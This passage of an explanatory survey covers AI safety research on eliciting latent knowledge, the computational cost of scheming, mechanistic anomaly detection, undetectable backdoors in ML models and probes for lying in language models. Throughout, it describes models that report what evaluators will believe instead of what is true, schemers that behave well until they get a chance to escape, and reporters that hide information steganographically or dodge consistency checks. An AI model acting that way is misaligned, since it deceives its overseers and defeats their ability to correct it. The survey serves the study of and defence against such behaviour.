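Denamganaï assumed that the agents did not know about the test or adapt to it. The test cannot detect codes carried by meaning, or sellers who share a reward and so keep prices high without needing to discuss it. Anwar and colleagues note that a behavioural comparison like theirs may fail to detect a message if the receiver does not act on it until after the test has ended.

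## Is it cheaper for a trained system to report what it knows or what people will believe?

A system that reports what it knows and one that reports what people will believe can give the same answers to every question people can check, so rewarding correct answers favours neither. But training may also favour smaller or faster systems, and several proposals for getting honest answers depend on the honest system being the smaller or faster of the two.

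### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. An AI system guards a diamond in the building. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences for one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

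Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe. Others might let a robber take it while the camera shows a false picture that people watching the video could not tell from a real one. To predict the false picture correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest in harder cases.

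Two different reporters would get perfect scores in this training. A direct translator finds the parts of the predictor that represent the diamond and describes what they represent in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. In easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree. If a robber tampers with the camera too skilfully for anyone to notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

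If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the simulator can score higher than the translator by reproducing those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect answers, to ask what would make training choose the translator when the two score equally. They treat the search for a training method as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a situation where it fails. The situation only has to be possible, so a counterexample shows that a method can fail, not that it usually would.

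### Penalties on size and computing time

Developers can add a training penalty for a feature they expect the simulator to have. Both reporters answer the training questions perfectly, so training would select the one with the smaller penalty.

One option is to penalise complex reporters, for instance by the amount of information needed to specify them. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, even if it answers only one kind of question. A translator only has to specify how the relevant human concepts correspond to parts of the predictor. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator can search those points for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault.

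The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's model of human thinking stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the translator may have to grow. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, for example, the translator needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms are people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a translator always needs 0.1% as many parameters as the predictor, while a simulator always needs 1 billion. The translator would then be larger than the simulator for any predictor with more than 1 trillion parameters.

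| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Smaller reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.1 billion | 1 billion | Translator |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 billion | Equal |
| 10 trillion | 10 billion | 1 billion | Simulator |

Honesty is cheaper at first, but becomes dearer once the predictor is more than 1,000 times the size of the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues describe a similar reversal in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. In their example, people see only the number of living cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and from these counts they infer the presence of objects that move, flicker or stay still. A simulator has to store the rules that people use for these objects, while a translator has to store the exact pattern of cells in each one. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion to the number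 of cells, but the rules grow more slowly. The translator can therefore be larger than the simulator, and also slower, because it has to check every cell in a pattern.

They acknowledge that their physics example isn't very realistic, and that it has a limit because the physical world is only finitely complex. But they note that the inner workings of existing neural networks already look complicated enough to make translation difficult.

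Penalising computing time seems more promising. A simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the whole video to answer even one question, whereas a translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. The time this saves may increase as the predictor grows.

The counterexample assumes that the human reasoning needed to answer the training questions is fairly easy to reproduce. The simulator's running time then stays the same as the predictor grows, while a translator for a predictor with 10 trillion variables may have to use many of them for each answer. Developers could include questions that require much harder reasoning, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, but both reporters might fail on those. Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones. They leave open whether a clever choice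 of training questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

### Penalties on what the reporter reads

A simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for both its own computation and the computation that produces the activations it reads. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen later rips. A translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but a simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because that determines whether a viewer will think the diamond is still there.

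The penalty fails when it is clear what people will believe before it is clear what is true. A more skilful robber might first make the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and only then try to steal the real one. Once the tampering is complete, viewers will believe the diamond is safe whatever happens next. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds good reason to think either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. The translator takes longer because it has to wait for the predictor to compute whether the theft succeeds.

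Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor, and it produces nonsense if paired with another that represents its knowledge differently. A simulator reads only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way.

A simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like. Before each answer, it checks for that predictor and outputs nonsense if it finds a different one. The check takes little computation, and it takes little memory if the predictor is simple to describe, as a physics simulation might be if every atom obeys the same few laws. A predictor can therefore be easy to recognise even when it is so large that translation takes a lot of computation. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a good predictor must also represent which starting arrangements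 of atoms are likely, and this includes everything it has learned about human psychology. That makes it much harder to describe, so they do not regard the question as completely settled.

### Comparing answers across cases

A simulator treats each case separately, so its answers may be inconsistent across cases. Developers might find two predicted worlds with nearly the same actions and videos, where the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that world, it may be reporting what people can see rather than what happened.

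Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical version of this check. Suppose that a harmless-looking action makes camera tampering much more likely, but people don't know this. According to the predictor, the action is followed by tampering 49% of the time and by a successful defence of the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, and that the two are very unlikely to happen together.

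A simulator would report tampering in about 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in about 25%, but hardly ever both in the same case. A translator would report tampering in 49% and a safe diamond in 1%, and one report would not tend to exclude the other. Developers could look for the simulator's artificial pattern and penalise it.

A dishonest reporter would have to give answers that look consistent under every check people might apply. If developers choose which cases to check at random, the reporter can't predict which of its other answers a new one has to match. Keeping up the false story may take more computation than translating what the system knows.

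But a reporter could also look for the patterns that people will check and adjust its answers to remove them. To do this, it has to know where human expectations go wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation, but a much smaller model might reveal the same errors. If that model is twice the size of the human model and the predictor is a trillion times the size, the reporter can run the smaller model repeatedly and still do less work than a translator. Christiano and colleagues call their general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and think it's quite possible that some check would give honesty a large advantage.

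The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, then offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexamples they face. Several entrants noticed that a simulator gives the same answer whenever two predicted videos are identical, even if a robber has stolen the diamond in only one of them. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's activations.

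A reporter can earn this reward by using the activations as a source of random numbers. In each case it picks a story that a viewer would find consistent with the video and answers as if that story were true. Its answers vary as the developers want, but they don't depend on what happened to the diamond. This randomising reporter can use almost as little computation as an ordinary simulator because it never has to interpret the activations.

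Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI model guess the predictor's activations. Random answers might not help much, but the reporter could hide the information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions on which people have no opinion, which is a form of steganography. Some entrants blocked these simple channels by restricting the form of the answers and checking their consistency. A reporter could get around these restrictions only if there were other details it could vary freely, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The Alignment Research Center considers this a substantial extra assumption, and awarded prizes to proposals that forced the Center to make it.

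Entrants also tried to take advantage of the fact that a translator can be small when the predictor is small. Developers could train a series of gradually larger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. If the first reporter is a translator, updating it slightly may always be easier than replacing it with a simulator. In the illustration above, a 10-trillion-parameter predictor could then have an honest reporter even though a simulator would be smaller.

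The counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way of predicting. It might start by tracking individual cells in the Game of Life, then begin to reason about whole objects as well. The translator would need a second set of translations, and adding a simulator for the new part could be easier. Whether the resulting reporter is honest could depend on how the predictor happened to represent the answer.

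None of these counterexamples shows that reporting what it knows is usually harder for a trained system than reporting what people will believe. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some method would work in every case at about 50%.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stated the problem mathematically. They describe training with a diagram that shows which variables affect which, what the AI agent can observe and what determines its reward. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely. In symbols, the answer y is honest if

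P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = z | observations) for every possible value z,

where P stands for the agent's own probabilities.

A football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside illustrates the difference between honesty and truthfulness. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the decision is honest but not truthful. For agents that are capable and well-informed enough, honest answers and truthful answers are the same. Developers who could check every answer could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers.

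In practice, the reward depends on an evaluator, which might be a person or a program. An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator believes, so the human simulator is one example.

An evaluator's mistakes are learnable if the agent can predict when the evaluator's verdict will differ from the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that when evaluators make such mistakes in training, every agent capable enough to maximise its training reward is dishonest. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of the programs that contain a certain subtle bug. An agent that recognises the bug earns the reward 10% of the time if it reports the program as faulty, and 90% of the time if it calls the program correct. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. If the reviewer gives the wrong verdict in a random 5% of cases, an honest agent still earns the reward 95% of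 the time, and no other strategy does better.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. In training, an agent that aims at the truth behaves identically to an evaluation simulator, which aims to match the evaluator, and both get the highest possible reward. The training method may produce the evaluation simulator if it is indifferent between equally capable agents, which the paper defines as being able to produce either one, as far as the developers know.

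The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which is that training can produce any agent with a perfect score. If a dishonest agent has a perfect score, then nothing guarantees honesty. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the dishonest agent. It also assumes that feedback depends only on what the developers can observe, which includes the agent's answers but not its beliefs.

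Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the agent has little to translate. Training can therefore fail to produce honesty even when honesty takes no extra work. In the 2021 counterexamples, by contrast, training favors the simulator because translation takes a lot of work.

The theorem does not rule out the penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered, because a method that favours smaller or faster reporters is not indifferent. Ordinary training may not be indifferent either, because it adjusts a network in small steps from a particular starting point, which might favour honest or dishonest agents even without a penalty. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing some of the feedback on the agent's internals. Developers can also reduce the danger by giving evaluators better tools, so that they misjudge fewer situations.

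The two agents give the same answers to the training questions, so the total variation distance between them is zero for a detector that sees only those answers. Their internals may still differ, because one computes what is true and the other, a simulator, computes what the evaluator will believe. Some prize entrants hoped to recognise a simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could be scrambled, as programmers obfuscate software, so that nobody could feasibly adapt it to predict people. If simulation needs much less computation than translation, even the scrambled version may need less. This does not show whether ordinary training would find such a reporter.

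### Does scheming take extra reasoning?

Researchers have had a similar dispute about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can later gain power and pursue goals its developers do not share. A scheming model seems to need extra reasoning to decide to behave well. Training that favours fast models might therefore remove scheming.

In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) considers this idea for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Suppose that a circuit predicts well only because it first reasons about whether it should and concludes that it should. A smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well. It would also be safer, since it could never decide to stop. If the reasoning can always be removed in this way, the smallest circuit for a task is never a schemer.

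This is hard to prove. The obvious approach is to show how to turn any scheming circuit into a smaller one that does the same task, but the scheming and the useful work may be so mixed together that no efficient procedure can separate them. A smaller circuit may still exist, but a proof can't rely on an efficient way to construct it. Christiano also thought the question had little direct practical importance, because almost all realistic training strongly favours simple solutions, which are not always fast.

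*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that even the smallest circuit could deceive. If a circuit has to handle a very wide range of tasks, storing a separate solution for each may take more gates than a general learning procedure that works out a solution when a task arrives. The smallest circuit would then contain the fastest learning procedure. But a penalty on the outer circuit's size does not automatically apply to what it learns, so the solutions it finds need not be the fastest, and one of them could be a schemer.

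Hubinger's conclusion assumes first that learning is the most efficient way to handle some set of tasks, and second that it produces deception on at least one of them. A commenter doubted the first assumption, since the argument that rules out unnecessary scheming should also rule out unnecessary learning and leave only good built-in rules. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where a stored list of answers would be enormous and a general search method is hard to beat. Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses any property of deception, so it would work for any other behaviour. The reason to expect deception therefore comes entirely from the second assumption.

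In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how much extra reasoning a schemer would need in practice. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or take over. Developers may set traps that look like such chances, which makes the checking harder. If the schemer also sabotages its work before a real chance comes, it has to plan the sabotage and keep its cover stories consistent.

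Scheming might save some complexity in return. Many different goals could lead a model to scheme, so training can choose a very simple one, while a model that aims to be honest and helpful needs more complicated concepts. Carlsmith makes a rough comparison of the two effects:

- **Extra reasoning:** A network with 1,000 layers might perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to do well in training takes 10 of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation.
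- **Simpler goal:** Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model, so replacing a concept like honesty with the simplest possible goal saves at most that much.

If a given percentage of computation matters as much as the same percentage of parameters, a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the parameters saved by its simpler goal by a factor of 1,000. The saving may be even smaller, because a schemer still has to understand honesty in order to fake it. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

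The result depends on how often the model has to reason about scheming. A language model runs its whole network once for each word or part of a word it writes. Suppose a model runs 1,000 times to produce an answer, but decides to do well in training just once, during the first run, and remembers the decision. The extra reasoning then uses 0.0001% of the total computation, the same percentage as the saving in parameters. A schemer might also do this reasoning at the same time as useful work, so that it causes no delay.

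Developers could try to make scheming harder by giving models less time and computing power, or by setting more convincing traps. But tight limits on time and computing power also make a model worse at its ordinary work. A very capable schemer might still find the extra reasoning easy, just as an adult can easily bluff children in a game.

Training could preserve the good behaviour while removing the reasoning behind it. Carlsmith notes that a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time. Training might then strengthen that conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a model that no longer schemes. If the goal survives, the model could keep deceiving its developers without repeating the original reasoning, so a detector that looked for that reasoning would find nothing. It is harder for the model to store an answer to whether it has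 a chance to escape, because that answer can change with each situation.

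## Can two causes of the same output be impossible to tell apart?

Developers may be able to do without an honest reporter if they can detect when a model reaches its usual answer in an unusual way. In the vault example, a predictor predicts that the cameras will show a diamond both when the diamond is safe and when a robber has faked the picture, but for different reasons. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope to find that difference in the predictor's internal computation, an approach they call mechanistic anomaly detection. This could work even if honesty takes more work than deception, but it requires a feasible way to tell the two causes apart, and there may not always be one.

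### The normal reason for a reading

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines the method. Developers collect cases in which they are confident nobody tampered with the cameras, then find an explanation for why the model predicts a diamond in them. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes between frames. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, they check whether that explanation still applies.

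Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber planned it that way, so the usual explanation for the unchanged picture fails. If the robber feeds the cameras a recording instead, the explanation fails because the cameras no longer receive light from the pedestal. The developers don't have to anticipate either trick.

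The method might also catch a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Center, discussed an example on Daniel Filan's podcast. A model checks the date before each action and plans to attack people from day 50. If training covers only 40 days, the model never misbehaves in training. But a full explanation of its good behaviour has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer applies, so a detector could flag the change without identifying what the model was about to do.

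Such a strict detector might also raise the alarm on New Year's Day, because that year never appeared in the model's training data. Xu expects false alarms to be rare when new cases come from the same source as the training data, perhaps one in a million after a million clean examples. But the world changes after training. Filan pointed out that a military adviser facing its first coup has to think about problems it has never considered. If the detector describes reasoning so loosely that this new thinking counts as familiar, waiting for a chance to take over may count as familiar too. Xu agreed that this objection was valid.

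### Why 561 passes a test for primes

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Christiano, 2022) uses prime numbers to show how two causes might be hard to tell apart. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without looking for its divisors. It divides aⁿ by n, where a is a smaller number called the base. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For example, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. But 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails. Computers can run this test quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits.

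A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every base. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). When the powers a, a², a³ and so on are divided by a prime p, the remainders repeat every p − 1 steps, so they repeat every 2 steps for 3, every 10 for 11 and every 16 for 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a for all three primes, and so for 561 as well. A prime such as 563 passes for the simpler reason that its only prime factor is itself, and 562 divides 562.

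Someone who assumed that every number passing the test was prime would usually be right, because there are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only 7 Carmichael numbers. But if they ask a program for a multiple of 7 between 100 and 10,000 that passes for every base, the only possible answers are 1,729, 2,821, 6,601 and 8,911, and none of them is prime.

In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a reassuring camera view. Primes correspond to cases where people really are safe, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering. Tampering may be rare among ordinary plans, but if keeping people safe is harder than faking the camera view, an AI system that searches for plans with reassuring results may mostly find ones that involve tampering.

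The Miller–Rabin test shows that 561 isn't prime by adding a small check. When n is prime, 1 and n − 1 (which acts as −1) are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. With base 2, 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, just as it would if 561 were prime. The test then keeps halving the exponent. 2²⁸⁰ also leaves 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 that is neither 1 nor −1, so 561 can't be prime. For any odd number that isn't prime, at least three quarters of bases show that it isn't, so the chance that ten random bases all fail to show it is less than one in a million.

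Christiano worried about being in the position of mathematicians until the 1970s, who knew the first test but not the better one. The two tests are similar, but Christiano saw no automatic way to turn one into the other. The better test is also more complicated, so it may be harder to learn. Similarly, training might produce a model that predicts camera views very well without giving anyone a feasible way to tell safety from tampering. Christiano suggested that such a model might not "know" whether the diamond was safe, in which case even an honest reporter could not reveal it.

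### A one-in-five chance

Christiano hoped for a general theorem that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. In 2022, Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some precise version was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. One reason for hope was that every function Christiano knew of that clearly gave the same output for two different reasons also had a known efficient way to tell which reason applied. Even primes and Carmichael numbers can be told apart with good tests. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a computation and yet be impossible to detect.

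But the theorem would apply to every possible computation, so it would have consequences for number theory and many other fields. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence for it, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to say what would count as a counterexample.

Some calculations also depend on a structure without revealing it. Suppose ten workers can each do some of ten jobs. A determinant calculated with random numbers can show with near certainty whether every worker can be given a different job, but it doesn't show which worker should get which job.

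If the theorem is false, many other approaches may fail too. Rewarding honest answers can't help if training has no feasible honest reporter to find. Studying the model's internals can't help if no feasible calculation on them separates the two causes. Christiano considered three fallbacks:

- **Better sensors:** Developers could install so many different sensors that tampering is harder than doing the task properly, and reject any plan whose records look odd. This resembles Jones's advice to open more channels. But a successful AI rebellion could eventually rewrite all the records.
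- **Detecting deliberate tampering:** If nobody could defeat the sensors by accident, a system that proposed a way to do so would probably have to aim at it. That aim might be detectable even if the predictor's reasons were not. But the system might also find such plans without distinguishing them from honest ones.
- **Checking what the model knows:** Developers could define what it means for a model to know that it is tampering, and then check that their model understands its situation well enough to know. Whether a number is prime may be an unusually bare fact. A model that understands cameras and people in detail may have more internal structure to examine.

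### Explanations for surprising behaviour

Mechanistic anomaly detection also requires developers to find an explanation of a model's behavior. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies this step as probably the main technical risk. Training could search for a model and its explanation together if the explanation were always smaller than the model, but it may be larger. For example, the rules of the Game of Life fit in perhaps 200 bits, while explaining a regularity in it may require describing a pattern of 250 cells. Developers might still find such a pattern by searching for about as long as the simulation runs, since the pattern has to arise by chance often enough to cause the regularity.

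The Alignment Research Center later turned its belief that explanations exist into a mathematical conjecture. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length and never turn two different strings into the same one.

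Consider a circuit on 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit acts like a random scrambler, each of these inputs has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If none does anyway, something in the circuit's structure should explain why. For example, the circuit might flip every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

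According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable hint of manageable length, which serves as an explanation. For 99% of random circuits, no hint makes it accept. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. But even if explanations always exist, they may be infeasible to find, or too general to distinguish tampering from safety.

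In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal of analysing a model's weights to estimate how often it does something. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the model on random inputs for the same amount of computing time. The Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ random runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could measure each separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

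The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports progress towards this goal. For simple networks with random weights, the Center estimated the average output without running them. The estimates were more accurate than sampling when the networks were wide. The Center is still working to extend the method to trained networks.

Telling causes apart is now an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's research programme. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher describes mechanistic anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner" and acknowledges that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

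### Backdoors that no feasible detector can find

Cryptographers have proved that someone who trains a model can hide some backdoors in it that no feasible detector can find. A backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. For example, the seller of a program that screens a bank's loan applications could get any application approved by changing a few digits.

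*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that undetectable backdoors exist for several kinds of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories.

| Models covered | What the detector may see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its answers to any inputs the detector chooses | One-way functions exist |
| Networks trained by the random Fourier features method | All the weights and training data | Certain problems on arbitrary lattices are hard in the worst case |
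| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | All the weights and training data | It is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a random network |

The first result covers every classifier. Someone who can read the weights might notice the backdoor, but even then they could not feasibly find an input that triggers it. In the other two results, the backdoored and clean models are computationally indistinguishable even to someone who can read all the weights. But both results involve simple networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed, while developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors could survive further training.

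The second result assumes that no feasible program can always find approximately the shortest steps between points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm applies to module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems of either kind. Other results in the same release strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices.

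The backdoor theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, not on this extra structure, so the new algorithm does not undermine it. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that lattice-based cryptography remains unbroken. The result for any classifier requires only one-way functions, which could exist even if every lattice problem were easy.

Users may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to an input and averaging the model's answers can cancel the effect of the small alterations that trigger a backdoor. This works only if the user knows roughly how small the alterations are.

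### When a defender can recognise a backdoor

Detection is easier if the defender sees an input that triggers the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker chooses a clean function that gives yes-or-no answers, and a trigger is drawn at random from the possible inputs. The attacker then makes an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from the clean function on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to decide which.

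With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the flexibility of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible combination of answers. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender's error rate is on the order of one in a million.

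The defender learns a new function from a small random sample of the given function's answers. A small enough sample will probably miss the inputs whose answers were altered, so the new function will probably give the normal answer on them. The defender repeats this many times and flags an input if most of the new functions disagree with the original on it. If a feasible algorithm can learn the class of functions, a feasible defence also exists.

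Some defences are much faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a tree has 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching one at least 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to lie that deep, so the defender can check how many questions led to the answer. This defence is based on how the model reached its answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to be.

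For circuits in general, however, no feasible defence can reliably do better than guessing whether an answer is normal or comes from the backdoor, even with the trigger and a complete description of the circuit. This is a worst-case result. It assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled by a strong method called indistinguishability obfuscation. Most cryptographers accept both assumptions.

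### What ordinary training produces

An undetectable backdoor can exist even if ordinary training would almost never produce one. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits in their proof. They think a trained model is more likely to be obscure in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to work out how neural networks reach their answers.

The positive results don't fully carry over to ordinary training either. The defender's guarantee in the game depends on the trigger being random. A model that behaves well only in situations it classifies as training might acquire its trigger from the training itself. New functions learned from its answers might then reproduce the deception. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that look for the part of a model that detects whether it is in training.

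Developers can also watch a model's training, which the defender in the game cannot do. Even with the scrambled circuit, a defender who knew the secret used to build it could easily find the trigger. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to record structure as training adds it to the weights. In one version of the plan, a second program builds an explanation while the model trains, which would roughly double the computing time. The Center considers this well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

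Researchers can also test whether they can tell causes apart in models that nobody has deliberately scrambled. The Alignment Research Center suggests a test using stories written by a language model. A character may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model predicts that the character would lie. A detector that had seen only the first kind of mistake should recognise the second as new.

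## Do language models carry an internal sign of lying?

Developers do not deliberately scramble ordinary language models, so these models' activations may reveal more than those of the specially built models in cryptographers' proofs. Several teams have trained probes that separate lies from honest answers with high accuracy, but it is harder to establish what the probes detect. A high score may mean that the model is lying, that it represents a statement as false, or only that its prompt told it to lie.

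### What lies would need to have in common

A probe learns from examples, so it can detect a new lie only if the model's activations share something with those behind its training examples. Smith and colleagues therefore treat the internal structure of deception as a separate problem from finding well-labelled lies. In the easiest case, the network computes a single feature, roughly "this reply is false", every time it lies, and a probe that found this feature would detect every lie. In the hardest case, the huge table of stored replies, the lies have nothing in common. A real model could also have several mechanisms, such as one for keeping a secret and another for flattering a user, and a probe trained on one might miss the other.

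Smith and colleagues also distinguish conditioned deception from tactical deception. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably resembles the opossum, because it has learned a response to a name and need not represent what Alice will think. Smith and colleagues warn that the two kinds of deception may have little in common internally. Most experiments use lies that researchers instructed or trained models to tell, because these are much easier to produce than planned deception.

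### How researchers train a probe

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers instruct a model, before the conversation starts, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They then ask it whether each of many statements is true and label each transcript "honest" or "lie". They train the probe on 70% of the statements and test it on the rest, so it cannot succeed by memorising facts.

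For each transcript, researchers record the activations at one layer of the network and one position in the text, often the end of the reply. This gives a list of numbers, h. The usual method, logistic regression, finds a weight for each number and a constant b, and computes

probability of a lie = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h is the sum of the activations after multiplying each by its weight. A total of 2 in the inner brackets gives a probability of 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until lies get high probabilities and honest answers get low ones. The language model itself stays the same.

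The method uses any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to lying. In this example every lie follows an order to deceive, so a probe that detected only the order would score perfectly but miss lies told without one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, all of this simple kind, and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well probes worked.

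The subject of a conversation can also skew a probe's results. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a simple probe on deceptive replies from Llama-3.3-70B. It fired far less on ordinary replies unrelated to deception, and Apollo suggested that the probe might partly be detecting text about deception. A fair test should therefore compare lies with honest replies from the same kind of situation.

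### Looking for extra work

People take slightly longer to lie than to tell the truth, but a standard language model does the same amount of computation for a false word as for a true one in a text of the same length. Any extra effort in lying would have to appear in another form, such as more complicated activations or longer reasoning.

Nyoma looked for more complicated activations. At each layer, the activations for a text form a table with one row for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A standard calculation splits the table into separate patterns and gives each a strength, σ, starting with the strongest. Nyoma's measure, residual rank, is the share of the total strength that lies outside the top eight:

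residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈)/(sum of all σ).

If the eight strongest patterns account for 90% of the total, the residual rank is 0.1. Nyoma interprets a higher value as a sign of conflict between the lie and the truth encoded in the model.

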